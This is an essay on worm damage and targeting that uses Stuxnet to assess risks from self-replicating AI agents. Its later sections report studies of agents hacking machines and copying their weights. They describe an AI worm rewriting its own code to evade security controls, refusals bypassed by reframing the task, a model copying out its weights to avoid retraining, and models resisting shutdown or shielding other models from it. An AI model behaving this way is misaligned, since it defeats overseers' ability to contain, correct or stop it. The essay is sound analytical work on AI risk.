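Most of the costs in the table come from Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026). He collected 93 published estimates for 24 costly computer attacks and failures since 1998 and chose one figure for each event. His list does not include Morris or Stuxnet.

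| Worm | Machines infected | What the payload did | Estimated cost and its reliability | Did the harm fall where intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | no payload; copies slowed machines | $100,000 to $10 million (GAO, citing a Harvard researcher); a guess, and a wide one | no known target |
| Code Red, 2001 | over 359,000 | defaced web pages, tried to flood one website | $2.25 billion (Johansmeyer); weak, secret methods | no, the website had moved |
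| Slammer, 2003 | at least 75,000 | no payload; copies clogged networks | $1 billion (Johansmeyer); weak, secret methods | no known target |
| Conficker, 2008 | probably millions | sold useless software | $200 million to $9.1 billion (ITPro); very weak | no particular target |
| WannaCry, 2017 | no firm count, probably hundreds of thousands | encrypted files for ransom | $4 billion (Johansmeyer); weak, an early forecast | no particular target |
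| NotPetya, 2017 | no firm count; at least 65 countries | destroyed data | $10 billion (White House, cited by Johansmeyer); fair, partly confirmed by companies | partly: heavily in Ukraine, but also far beyond it |
| Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010 | about 100,000 | changed the speed of centrifuges at one plant | no published estimate | almost entirely |

### How far to trust the costs

Many of the older figures come from firms that sold security services and kept their methods secret. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, compared two such firms for the US Congress. Their estimates were close for Code Red ($2.62 billion and $2.75 billion) and Slammer ($1.05 billion and $1.25 billion). For SoBig, an email worm from 2003, the estimates were $30.91 billion and $1.10 billion. Because these differ 28-fold, the agreement on the other two worms may be luck. Cashell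 and colleagues call the methodology "basically anecdotal".

The costs and infection counts don't always cover the same events. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy give a cost of more than $2.6 billion that includes later strains, but the count of 359,000 machines covers only one version of the worm over 14 hours. Dividing the cost by the count would overstate the cost per machine.

The $9 billion estimate of Conficker's cost is weaker than it looks. Johansmeyer found four sources that all gave roughly that figure. But ITPro reports that the Cyber Security Institute, an advocacy group, had estimated a range of $200 million to $9.1 billion by extrapolating from studies of earlier attacks. The four sources probably repeated the top figure without the bottom one. Both ends of the range work out at between $900 and $1,000 per infected machine, so they differ mainly in the number of machines.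 The higher machine count is more plausible, since ICANN (2010), the body that coordinates internet domain names, found that estimates varied widely but were all in the millions.

The $4 billion loss figure for WannaCry began as a forecast by Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk. CBS News reported on 16 May 2017, four days after the outbreak began, that losses "could reach" that amount.

The $10 billion damage estimate for NotPetya has better support, though less than it seems. Johansmeyer rejected two figures as outliers, $3 billion and $57 billion, which were the ends of a range from the research organisation RAND. The other estimates he found were between $8 billion and $10 billion, but the $8 billion came from an off-the-cuff remark he had made himself at a workshop. The White House figure is more credible than the others because six large companies, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk,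 reported losses of about $2.3 billion between them.

The cost of Stuxnet's infections, excluding the damage to Iran's centrifuges, can be estimated only roughly. At Conficker's rate of up to $1,000 a machine, 100,000 infections would have cost at most $100 million. If each machine took an hour of a technician's time at $50 an hour, the total would be $5 million.

### Three rankings

| Worm | By reach | By total cost | By harm to an intended target |
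|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 1st | 2nd | no particular target |
| Code Red | 2nd | 4th | 3rd (missed its target) |
| WannaCry | 3rd | 3rd | no particular target |
| Stuxnet | 4th | 6th | 2nd |
| Slammer | 5th | 5th | no known target |
| Morris | 6th | 7th | no known target |
| NotPetya | no firm count | 1st | 1st |

Stuxnet infected an ordinary number of machines for a worm, and it spread slowly. Code Red infected more than 2,000 machines a minute at its peak, according to CAIDA. At that rate, it would have taken 50 minutes to infect as many machines as Stuxnet did in 15 months.

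Several rankings in the table are uncertain. Code Red and WannaCry could swap places by reach. If Conficker cost only $200 million, it falls from second to fifth by cost. But after adjusting for inflation, Johansmeyer puts Conficker ahead of NotPetya, at $15.9 billion against $13 billion.

The Morris worm would rank first if reach were measured by the share of the internet infected. The press figure of 6,000 machines came from an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Early in 1989, a database listed just over 60,000 computers on the internet, a tenth of which is about 6,000. The Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 would still be 2 to 5 per cent of that total.

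NotPetya did the most harm to its target if that target was Ukraine as a whole, as the White House implied. Axios cites ESET's figure that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. That is probably a share of infected machines, not of money. If it were a share of the $10 billion, the rest of the world would have lost $2 billion, which is less than the six companies reported. But even if Ukraine lost only $1 billion, the 1,000 centrifuges Stuxnet broke would have had to cost $1 million each to match that loss, which is hard to believe of an old design that Iran was mass-producing.

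Ranking Stuxnet and NotPetya by the share of serious harm that fell on the target reverses their order. Nearly all of the serious harm from Stuxnet fell on one plant, while NotPetya's victims included an American drug company and a Danish shipping line.

### One centrifuge for every hundred infections

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, so

1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01 centrifuges per infected computer

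or one centrifuge for every hundred infections. Without the centrifuges that would have failed anyway, the number falls to between 565 and 850, or one for every 118 to 177 infections.

This average describes hardly any of the infected computers. There is no confirmed case of a company losing a machine from its production line, although by this average a company with 1,000 infected PCs would be expected to lose about ten. The average also depends on infections that had nothing to do with the damage. If the worm had reached another 100,000 office computers, the average would have halved even though the same number of centrifuges had been damaged. Most of the recorded infections came after inspectors had found the damaged cascades, so the average did fall in roughly this way.

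Counting the motor controllers, one per cascade, makes more sense. If all the losses were in the 11 cascades that Iran partly disconnected, each controller lost an average of about 91 of its 164 centrifuges. An infection therefore did either almost no harm or a great deal, depending on whether the equipment passed the target checks. Estimating the danger of such a worm requires knowing how many sites would pass and how much damage it would do at each.

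### Whether a goal explains the difference

Stuxnet's makers gained very little from infecting a PC unless it brought the worm closer to Natanz or told them something about the people who worked there. People who run ransomware or networks of hijacked PCs gain from every extra machine. Code Red's makers also had a reason to infect as many machines as possible, because they wanted to knock a particular website offline and each machine would add to the flood of traffic. That goal was even simpler than the one Stuxnet's makers had, so having a definite goal doesn't by itself explain Stuxnet's unusual record.

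Code Red's makers also chose a poor way to identify their target, a numerical address that the White House could change. Stuxnet checked for the plant's converters and motor speeds, which Iran could not have changed so easily and had no reason to change while the worm was secret.

Stuxnet's makers could use such checks because they had money, intelligence about the plant and a way to test the code. Symantec estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. That is two and a half to five years of work for one person. At an assumed $200,000 a year per developer, it would cost between $500,000 and $1 million, which a successful criminal group could afford. The estimate seems to be for the later version of the worm, so the pressure attack probably took additional work.

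The developers' pay was probably a small part of the total cost. Symantec notes that the attackers needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or an earlier program may have stolen, and a copy of its control equipment for testing. The two chip makers whose signing certificates they used had offices close together, so Symantec thought someone might have physically broken into both. Langner suggests that the attackers' intelligence about the plant was very detailed.

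Testing was probably the most expensive part. Langner thinks the attackers used a working test cascade with real uranium gas, which he considers out of reach for terrorists and organised crime. He infers that the cascade existed from the complexity of the code, but the inference fits Zetter's report of an American test in 2006. Nobody has published the cost of the test or of the operation. Langner still calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" compared with conventional ones.

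These resources explain why the payload could work at Natanz, but not why it left other plants unharmed. A rich attacker can also build a worm that attacks indiscriminately. In *A Worst-Case Worm*, a study described by Redmond Channel Partner (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson imagined a state trying to do as much economic damage to the United States as possible. They assumed that it would attack common Windows services, and crudely estimated the damage at $50 billion.

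NotPetya is a better test than an imaginary worm because its history resembles Stuxnet's. According to the British and American governments, it too had a state behind it. The White House called it part of an "ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine" in a statement quoted in *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia* (Sobczak, 2018). The attackers released it through a Ukrainian software firm, much as Stuxnet's attackers had started by infecting Iranian automation companies. It then spread through the networks of companies with offices in several countries.

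The main difference was the payload. On office computers abroad, Stuxnet hid some files and stayed dormant, whereas NotPetya destroyed data. Fortune (2018) reports that Maersk lost $300 million and had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers. If it replaced 50,000 machines, the loss was $6,000 per machine. At that rate, a version of Stuxnet that wiped all of the roughly 100,000 computers it infected would have cost about $600 million, even with its limits on copying.

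NotPetya's makers could have added at least a crude check, such as running the payload only on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting, which Conficker's first version also checked for. That would have spared many offices abroad. They evidently didn't think this was worth doing, or didn't mind the damage elsewhere. The same White House statement called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

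So a goal does not by itself limit the harm. Stuxnet's makers had a reason to check for their target because it was narrow and damage anywhere else could have exposed the operation. Sparing bystanders took much less knowledge than hitting Natanz, because even a rough check for the right converters would have excluded almost every other factory. Breaking centrifuges without being caught required the intelligence and the tests. It is impossible to say how much the narrow target, the need for secrecy, the intelligence and the tests each contributed to limiting the harm, because Stuxnet's makers had all of them, and no known worm had an equally narrow physical target but a small budget.

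### What the record leaves out

Stuxnet is nearly unique. The closest comparisons are its own earlier version and fast16, which also came from a state or someone with similar means. One success is not enough to estimate how often such a worm would work or how often its checks would fail. David Harley of ESET, writing in SecurityWeek in 2010, called Stuxnet only "semi-targeted" because its copying was much less selective than its payload. He added that by then, targeted attackers rarely used self-copying programs.

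The six other worms aren't a fair sample either, because they are famous for spreading fast or costing a lot. Johansmeyer included only events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, partly because smaller ones get little public attention. The average cost in his list is $14.8 billion, but it covers only the worst cases, so it is a poor guide to what a worm usually costs.

A small calculation shows how this affects estimates of harm. Suppose that worm *i* causes harm *hᵢ* and has a probability *pᵢ* of becoming publicly known. With many worms, the average harm among the known ones will be close to

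Σ pᵢhᵢ / Σ pᵢ

so worms that are easy to notice count for more. Take 100 imaginary worms, of which ten are loud and 90 are quiet. Each loud one costs $1 billion and always becomes known. Only one in ten of the quiet ones does.

- If each quiet worm costs $1 million, researchers know of 19 worms with an average cost of about $527 million. The true average for all 100 is about $101 million, so the record overstates the usual harm fivefold.
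- If each quiet worm does $2 billion of hidden damage, the known average is about $1.47 billion and the true one $1.9 billion. Now the record understates the harm.

The record therefore exaggerates the usual harm if more damaging worms are easier to notice. That is probably true of worms that clog networks or lock files, because the damage alerts people. Many worms that never spread beyond one office must be missing from the record, and including them would lower the average harm.

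It may not be true of sabotage, where the attacker wants the damage to look like something else. fast16 was not publicly recognised for about two decades, and nobody has estimated the cost of the work it ruined. Langner thinks the earlier Stuxnet might never have been discovered without the later version, which was much easier to spot. If the attackers had stopped in 2008, researchers might now know Natanz only as a plant with unreliable centrifuges.

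The attention a virus gets also depends on what interests researchers. Harley recalls Whale, a large and complicated virus of the early 1990s that became notorious even though it copied itself badly. Another researcher suggested that Whale spread mainly when antivirus specialists sent each other samples.

Even when people notice an attack, its victims may not disclose the cost. Cashell and colleagues list several reasons, including lawsuits, falling share prices and IT staff who fear for their jobs. In a 2003 survey of 530 American organisations, 75 per cent reported financial losses from computer crime, but only 47 per cent could say how much. Only 30 per cent of those that had suffered intrusions had told the police. These gaps make cost estimates for known attacks too low, while leaving out minor worms makes the average cost per worm too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors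 to cancel out.

Johansmeyer's list places 82 per cent of the losses between 1998 and 2004, and he concludes from it that costly attacks have become rarer. That is reasonable for losses of billions of dollars, which are hard to hide. The list is weaker evidence about sabotage, since attackers may have become harder to detect without becoming less harmful.

The record also distorts any estimate of how reliable target checks are. If a worm like Stuxnet had wrecked an unrelated factory, investigators would probably have traced the cause and published it. No such case is known, which is slight evidence that the checks are reliable. But a worm that searched for one plant and never found it would leave no damage to investigate, so the number of failed attempts is unknown.

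## What Stuxnet can and cannot tell us about self-copying AI

People who write about AI draw opposite lessons from Stuxnet. They use it because it is the best-documented program that copied itself, pursued a narrow aim and broke machinery without anyone steering it, even though it is only one case and the record leaves out most worms that avoid notice.

### Two arguments from one worm

The reassuring argument starts from the large but bounded damage that worms have done so far. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, a quarter of the figure Johansmeyer chose, and NotPetya about $10 billion. They describe Stuxnet's economic damage as relatively limited. The second step is the claim that a program with a definite aim benefits from staying small and hidden, because extra infections don't advance that aim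 and make discovery more likely. The evidence for this claim is mainly Stuxnet's own history.

Other writers make the related claim that an assigned task gives a program no reason to preserve or multiply itself. A post on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's Substack says today's AI systems have "myopic, pre-programmed objectives" and no stake in their own survival. Its example is an AI agent that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. There is no evidence that the agent resisted when the site's security team stepped in. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a September 2025 study that argued that a system's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy of itself.

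*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay posted in April 2023, uses the worm for the opposite purpose, to answer sceptics who could not see how a computer program might hurt anyone. In its scenario, a vastly superhuman AI secretly breaks into rival companies and installs copies of itself, and later hides its control by showing false information on screens, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. A 2015 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, had already suggested that Stuxnet's targeted effects met some of the requirements of "dangerous autonomous pseudo-intelligence".

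Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One called it exploratory engineering rather than a forecast, meaning that it sketches what could happen under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. Another pointed out that the AI in the story uses drones, robot factories and laboratories to kill, so people could guard those instead of worrying about intelligence itself. The attack on Natanz partly supports the second objection. Stuxnet could break centrifuges only because the controllers accepted any program that came from an engineering computer.

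A more careful version of the worrying argument does not assume superhuman AI. In this version, a goal raises the harm per infection because the program looks for the machines where it can do the most damage, and Stuxnet's limits came from its makers rather than from its having a goal. NotPetya is the best evidence for the second claim. Halstead and Righetti write that its design was meant to confine the damage to Ukraine. If so, a state had a definite aim, tried to limit the harm, and still hit companies around the world. Halstead and Righetti also weaken the claim that the damage from worms is naturally bounded. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because of an accidental kill switch, and they estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have cost around $100 billion.

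The two arguments concern different parts of one product. Let *N* be the number of infected machines, *q* the share of infections that lead to the payload acting, and *h* the harm each time it does. Then

total harm = N · q · h

For Stuxnet, *N* was about 100,000. If the payload acted on 11 controllers, *q* was about 0.0001 and *h* about 91 centrifuges, which gives the familiar total of about 1,000. On the reassuring view, a definite aim keeps *N* and *q* small, while on the worrying view it makes *h* large. Stuxnet's tiny *q* and large *h* fit these views, but its large *N* doesn't fit the reassuring one. Its *q* was tiny because people wrote five checks into the code, so whether an AI worm would resemble Stuxnet depends largely on who or what would set *q*.

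### What AI systems can do now

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. An AI agent is a program that lets such a model run commands on a computer and read the results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working copy of itself, including the weights and all the software it needs, on other machines without human supervision.

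Until 2025, researchers tested only parts of this. In 2024, Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and his colleagues showed that an agent with access to its own weights could copy them and start a second instance. In another of Pan's studies, 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Also in 2024, the evaluation organisation METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate threat. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four skills: obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, installing them elsewhere and staying there. They tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat yet, though the models succeeded at many of the components.

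Pan's agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, and RepliBench scored each skill separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the steps together. The agents had to break into another machine through a flaw in its website, install a model there and get it to answer questions. Models sometimes refused the task. The published success rates exclude those runs, but the table also shows the rates with refusals included.

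| Model | Working copy, without refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
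| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

"Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead, so their results show that they can install a model, not that Claude or GPT could escape. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada with a single prompt and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

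Calculating a reproduction number from these figures also requires knowing how many suitable machines each copy can reach. In a series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. At 6 per cent, a copy would have to make 17 attempts, on average, to produce one further copy. It could easily do so if it could reach hundreds of suitable machines, but not if it could reach only two. The prompt named the machine to attack, so the experiment didn't test how many a copy could find. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

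The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator from the same group that removes this obstacle by assuming an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The group calls this an upper limit. Each target in the real experiment had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and an expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared such test environments to "soft jelly".

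In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that had to find its own targets. In each of 15 runs, they released it into an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. It used an open-weight model that fits on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs large AI models. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Only 44 per cent of attempts to break in succeeded. The others failed mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code, but other copies kept trying. The network was easier to attack than a real one, since every machine had at least one planted flaw and none ran defensive software.

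Anthropic tested smaller models in October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process, reaching all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Zhou and Freeman predict, by extrapolating from past progress, that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

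Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. He is right that we can learn little from such a test about how often the worm would get into a protected device, or whether a model would ever start copying itself unprompted. But his objection doesn't undermine the finding that one open-weight model could carry out every step after the break-in.

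As these abilities grew, two leading companies gave them less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Size and hardware

Stuxnet was about half a megabyte. A large AI model might be 500 gigabytes, a million times as much. The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection, so at 100 megabits a second

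500 gigabytes · 8 / 100 megabits per second = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

| What has to cross the network | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 0.5 MB | 0.04 seconds |
| Model with 26 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each | 13 GB | 17 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as copied by Air and colleagues | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| Illustrative large model | 500 GB | 11 hours 7 minutes |

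Eleven hours is slow for a worm, but that delay alone would do little to limit its spread. If every copy made one more copy every 11 hours, a single infection would grow to 100,000 in under eight days, while Stuxnet took 15 months to reach that number.

Hardware is a much stronger limit on spread. Stuxnet could run on almost any 32-bit Windows PC, but a 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, seven of these cost roughly $18 to $28 an hour. Few machines outside data centres have comparable hardware, and their owners are likely to notice when somebody else is using it.

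An attacker could get around this by using a smaller model. Nolan describes how Anthropic's researchers split one with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or $825 for the set. The model ran, but slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on such devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about 50 days to reach 100,000.

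Guan and colleagues used a mixed design in which copies on ordinary machines sent queries to copies on machines with GPUs, so one captured GPU could serve many small copies. In the main runs, though, the researchers' own GPUs handled the queries. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a new GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

The worm could also stay as small as Stuxnet and send prompts to a model hosted by a company. But the company could close the account, and the worm would lose its ability to plan. This option also fails against a target like Natanz, because a program behind an air gap can't reach a model outside it. A 13-gigabyte model would fit on a USB stick, but an engineer's laptop would run it very slowly, if at all.

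### Who sets the target and the limits

Stuxnet's makers wrote their target into the code as numbers, such as device types and motor speeds. Someone using an AI worm could describe the target in words and let the model judge whether a machine fits. An incident in July 2026 shows how that judgment can go wrong. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic told its models that they were working in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the test environment did have access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

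People caused that mistake, but Stuxnet would have been less vulnerable to it, because its target checks tested the equipment itself.

An attacker could add such fixed checks to an AI worm. Guan and colleagues suggest that states that want precision might do so to keep selective access to many systems. But Guan and colleagues designed their own worm to take over as many machines as possible. It had a definite goal and was still as indiscriminate as Slammer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that having a goal limits a program's spread.

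Stuxnet also couldn't change its own limits on copying. Only the attackers could, by releasing a new version or new settings. Guan and colleagues never instructed their worm to modify itself, but it sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on a machine. A program that can do this might also remove its own end date. The researchers concluded that they couldn't trust any safeguard within the worm's reach, and enforced all containment from outside the machines it could control.

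Some limits are in the weights, where the program can't easily edit them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent which copies its weights makes a perfect copy, so there is no evolution from one generation to the next. If the original model reliably refused to attack hospitals, its copies would too. This supports the reassuring argument, but the notes and code around the weights can still change. In Anthropic's tests, small models that left notes for later copies raised their success rate at one setup task from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent.

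Refusals are also unreliable. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B, using the same weights throughout, refused in 77 of 124 runs against one target, none of 114 against the next, and 327 of 421 at the third step. Describing the task as a security competition or a safety evaluation could also get around a refusal, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. By contrast, every copy of Stuxnet had the same limit on USB sticks, though that limit was loose.

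### Whether the aim has an end

The best-known argument that AI goals have no natural stopping point is a thought experiment. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, the researcher Krueger imagines a system that has to calculate the digits of pi. A better computer would help, money would buy one, and so on. "There's no natural end to that cycle of reasoning," he says.

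Stuxnet is less of a counterexample to Krueger's argument than it seems. Its end date applied only to the copying, and the payload would have continued its attack until someone reloaded the controller's program. But Stuxnet never looked for more centrifuges or computing power to do the job better, because its code couldn't make such a plan. An AI agent can make plans like that, so the argument applies to it in a way that it didn't to Stuxnet.

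Experiments on whether agents reason like this have had mixed results. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that measured ability at replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but recorded no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took steps to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control group.

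Google DeepMind's research is most relevant to the role of a goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the company's researchers traced earlier cases of models resisting shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing. The article also reports a contrary result from Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, whose team saw models protect other models from shutdown although the prompt never mentioned it.

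DeepMind's result supports the claim that strongly emphasising a goal makes an AI system more dangerous, but it also suggests that developers can avoid much of the danger by wording their instructions carefully. An attacker who releases a worm has no reason to take that care. Boudry's example of the agent that stopped when Hugging Face intervened is weaker evidence, because it is one case, and an agent whose task required it to survive might have behaved differently.

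### Learning about a plant without spies

Stuxnet's makers had to gather inside knowledge of Natanz before they could write the payload. Software can now do some of that work. The worm built by Guan and colleagues started with no information about the network. It correctly identified the flaw in 82 per cent of its attempts and found an average of 31.3 flaws in each run. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

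A similar program on an infected engineering computer at Natanz could have read the Step 7 projects, which contained the valve labels, the number of cascades and the motor settings. These made up much of what Stuxnet 0.5 checked for. The attackers might then not have needed to know the layout in advance, and a change in the number of centrifuges per cascade would not have made their code useless.

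But the projects don't contain the speed at which an IR-1 rotor breaks, or how long a cascade can stand five times its normal pressure without anyone becoming suspicious. Some of that is in published work on centrifuges. The rest came from spying and, if Langner is right, from experiments with uranium gas. None of the AI worm studies involved a physical process, and the machines in them ran common software with well-documented flaws.

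Trial and error is also much riskier in a plant. Guan's worm could fail at more than half its attempts to break in and still spread, because a failed attempt on a test server had no consequences. A failed attempt on a controller might stop the process and bring in engineers, as happened with Triton. AI therefore reduces the number of tasks an attacker needs people for, most of all in crude attacks. Forescout's experiment with Claude is consistent with this, since it ended with a controller that no longer worked at all.

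Stuxnet's payload was harmless almost everywhere, partly because it was built to work against only one plant. A worm that could find some way to do damage at each site it reached would not need to search for a particular plant, and *q* could approach 1.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days, an extraordinary number in 2010. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from release in April 2026, as capable of finding more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people thought were highly secure. Someone has to check and repair each flaw. At one working day per flaw, ten thousand would take one engineer about 45 years.

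Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to creating a worm like WannaCry is developing what they call an elite exploit, which takes over widely used software with high privileges and without the victim clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits developed by the NSA, and both worms appeared within two months of the leak that made those exploits public. In a survey that ended in January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among forecasters. Because of Mythos, they now think both dates look conservative.

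The survey's median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents were asked to assume that ability. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so this is a rough guide at best.

A worm may not need unknown flaws. In the study by Guan and colleagues, three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When given public descriptions of these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Stuxnet's makers had to build every exploit into the worm, even the one for a Windows print flaw that a magazine had already described. A worm that looks up new flaws itself doesn't need its makers to add exploits after its release.

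Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Most of those surveyed thought that giving trusted defenders a new model four months before everyone else would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months would be enough. Finding the flaw was not enough to stop WannaCry, because many owners had not installed a patch that had been available for months when the worm struck.

### Calling it back

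Stuxnet's makers could reach its copies through the command servers until Iran blocked the connection. They had no way to remove the payload from a controller. An AI worm that runs on captured machines might not have a central server to block. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, surviving copies take over the work of copies that defenders remove, and they can reinfect a machine after its owner has cleaned it. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI.

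That warning is too strong for the largest models. Nolan notes that these have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. It fits small open-weight models better, because no company controls where they run.

Patches are also less effective against an AI worm. Fixing one flaw kept Slammer out, but a worm that works out a new attack for each machine can try another way in. But the worms in these studies were slow and conspicuous. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning among the signs of a self-copying agent. Guan's worm spread far more slowly than Code Red, taking about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network.

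Five days would help defenders only if they detected the intrusion within that time, and the median company takes ten days, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. The researchers also deliberately left out any means of hiding, which a real attacker would probably add.

A copy can reach only the machines its host is connected to. This slowed Stuxnet, and it may be the most dependable limit on self-copying AI too. Guan and colleagues let every machine on their test network reach every other, and call this a worst case. They recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access. These measures work without cooperation from the worm or its makers, even if nobody knows the worm's goal.
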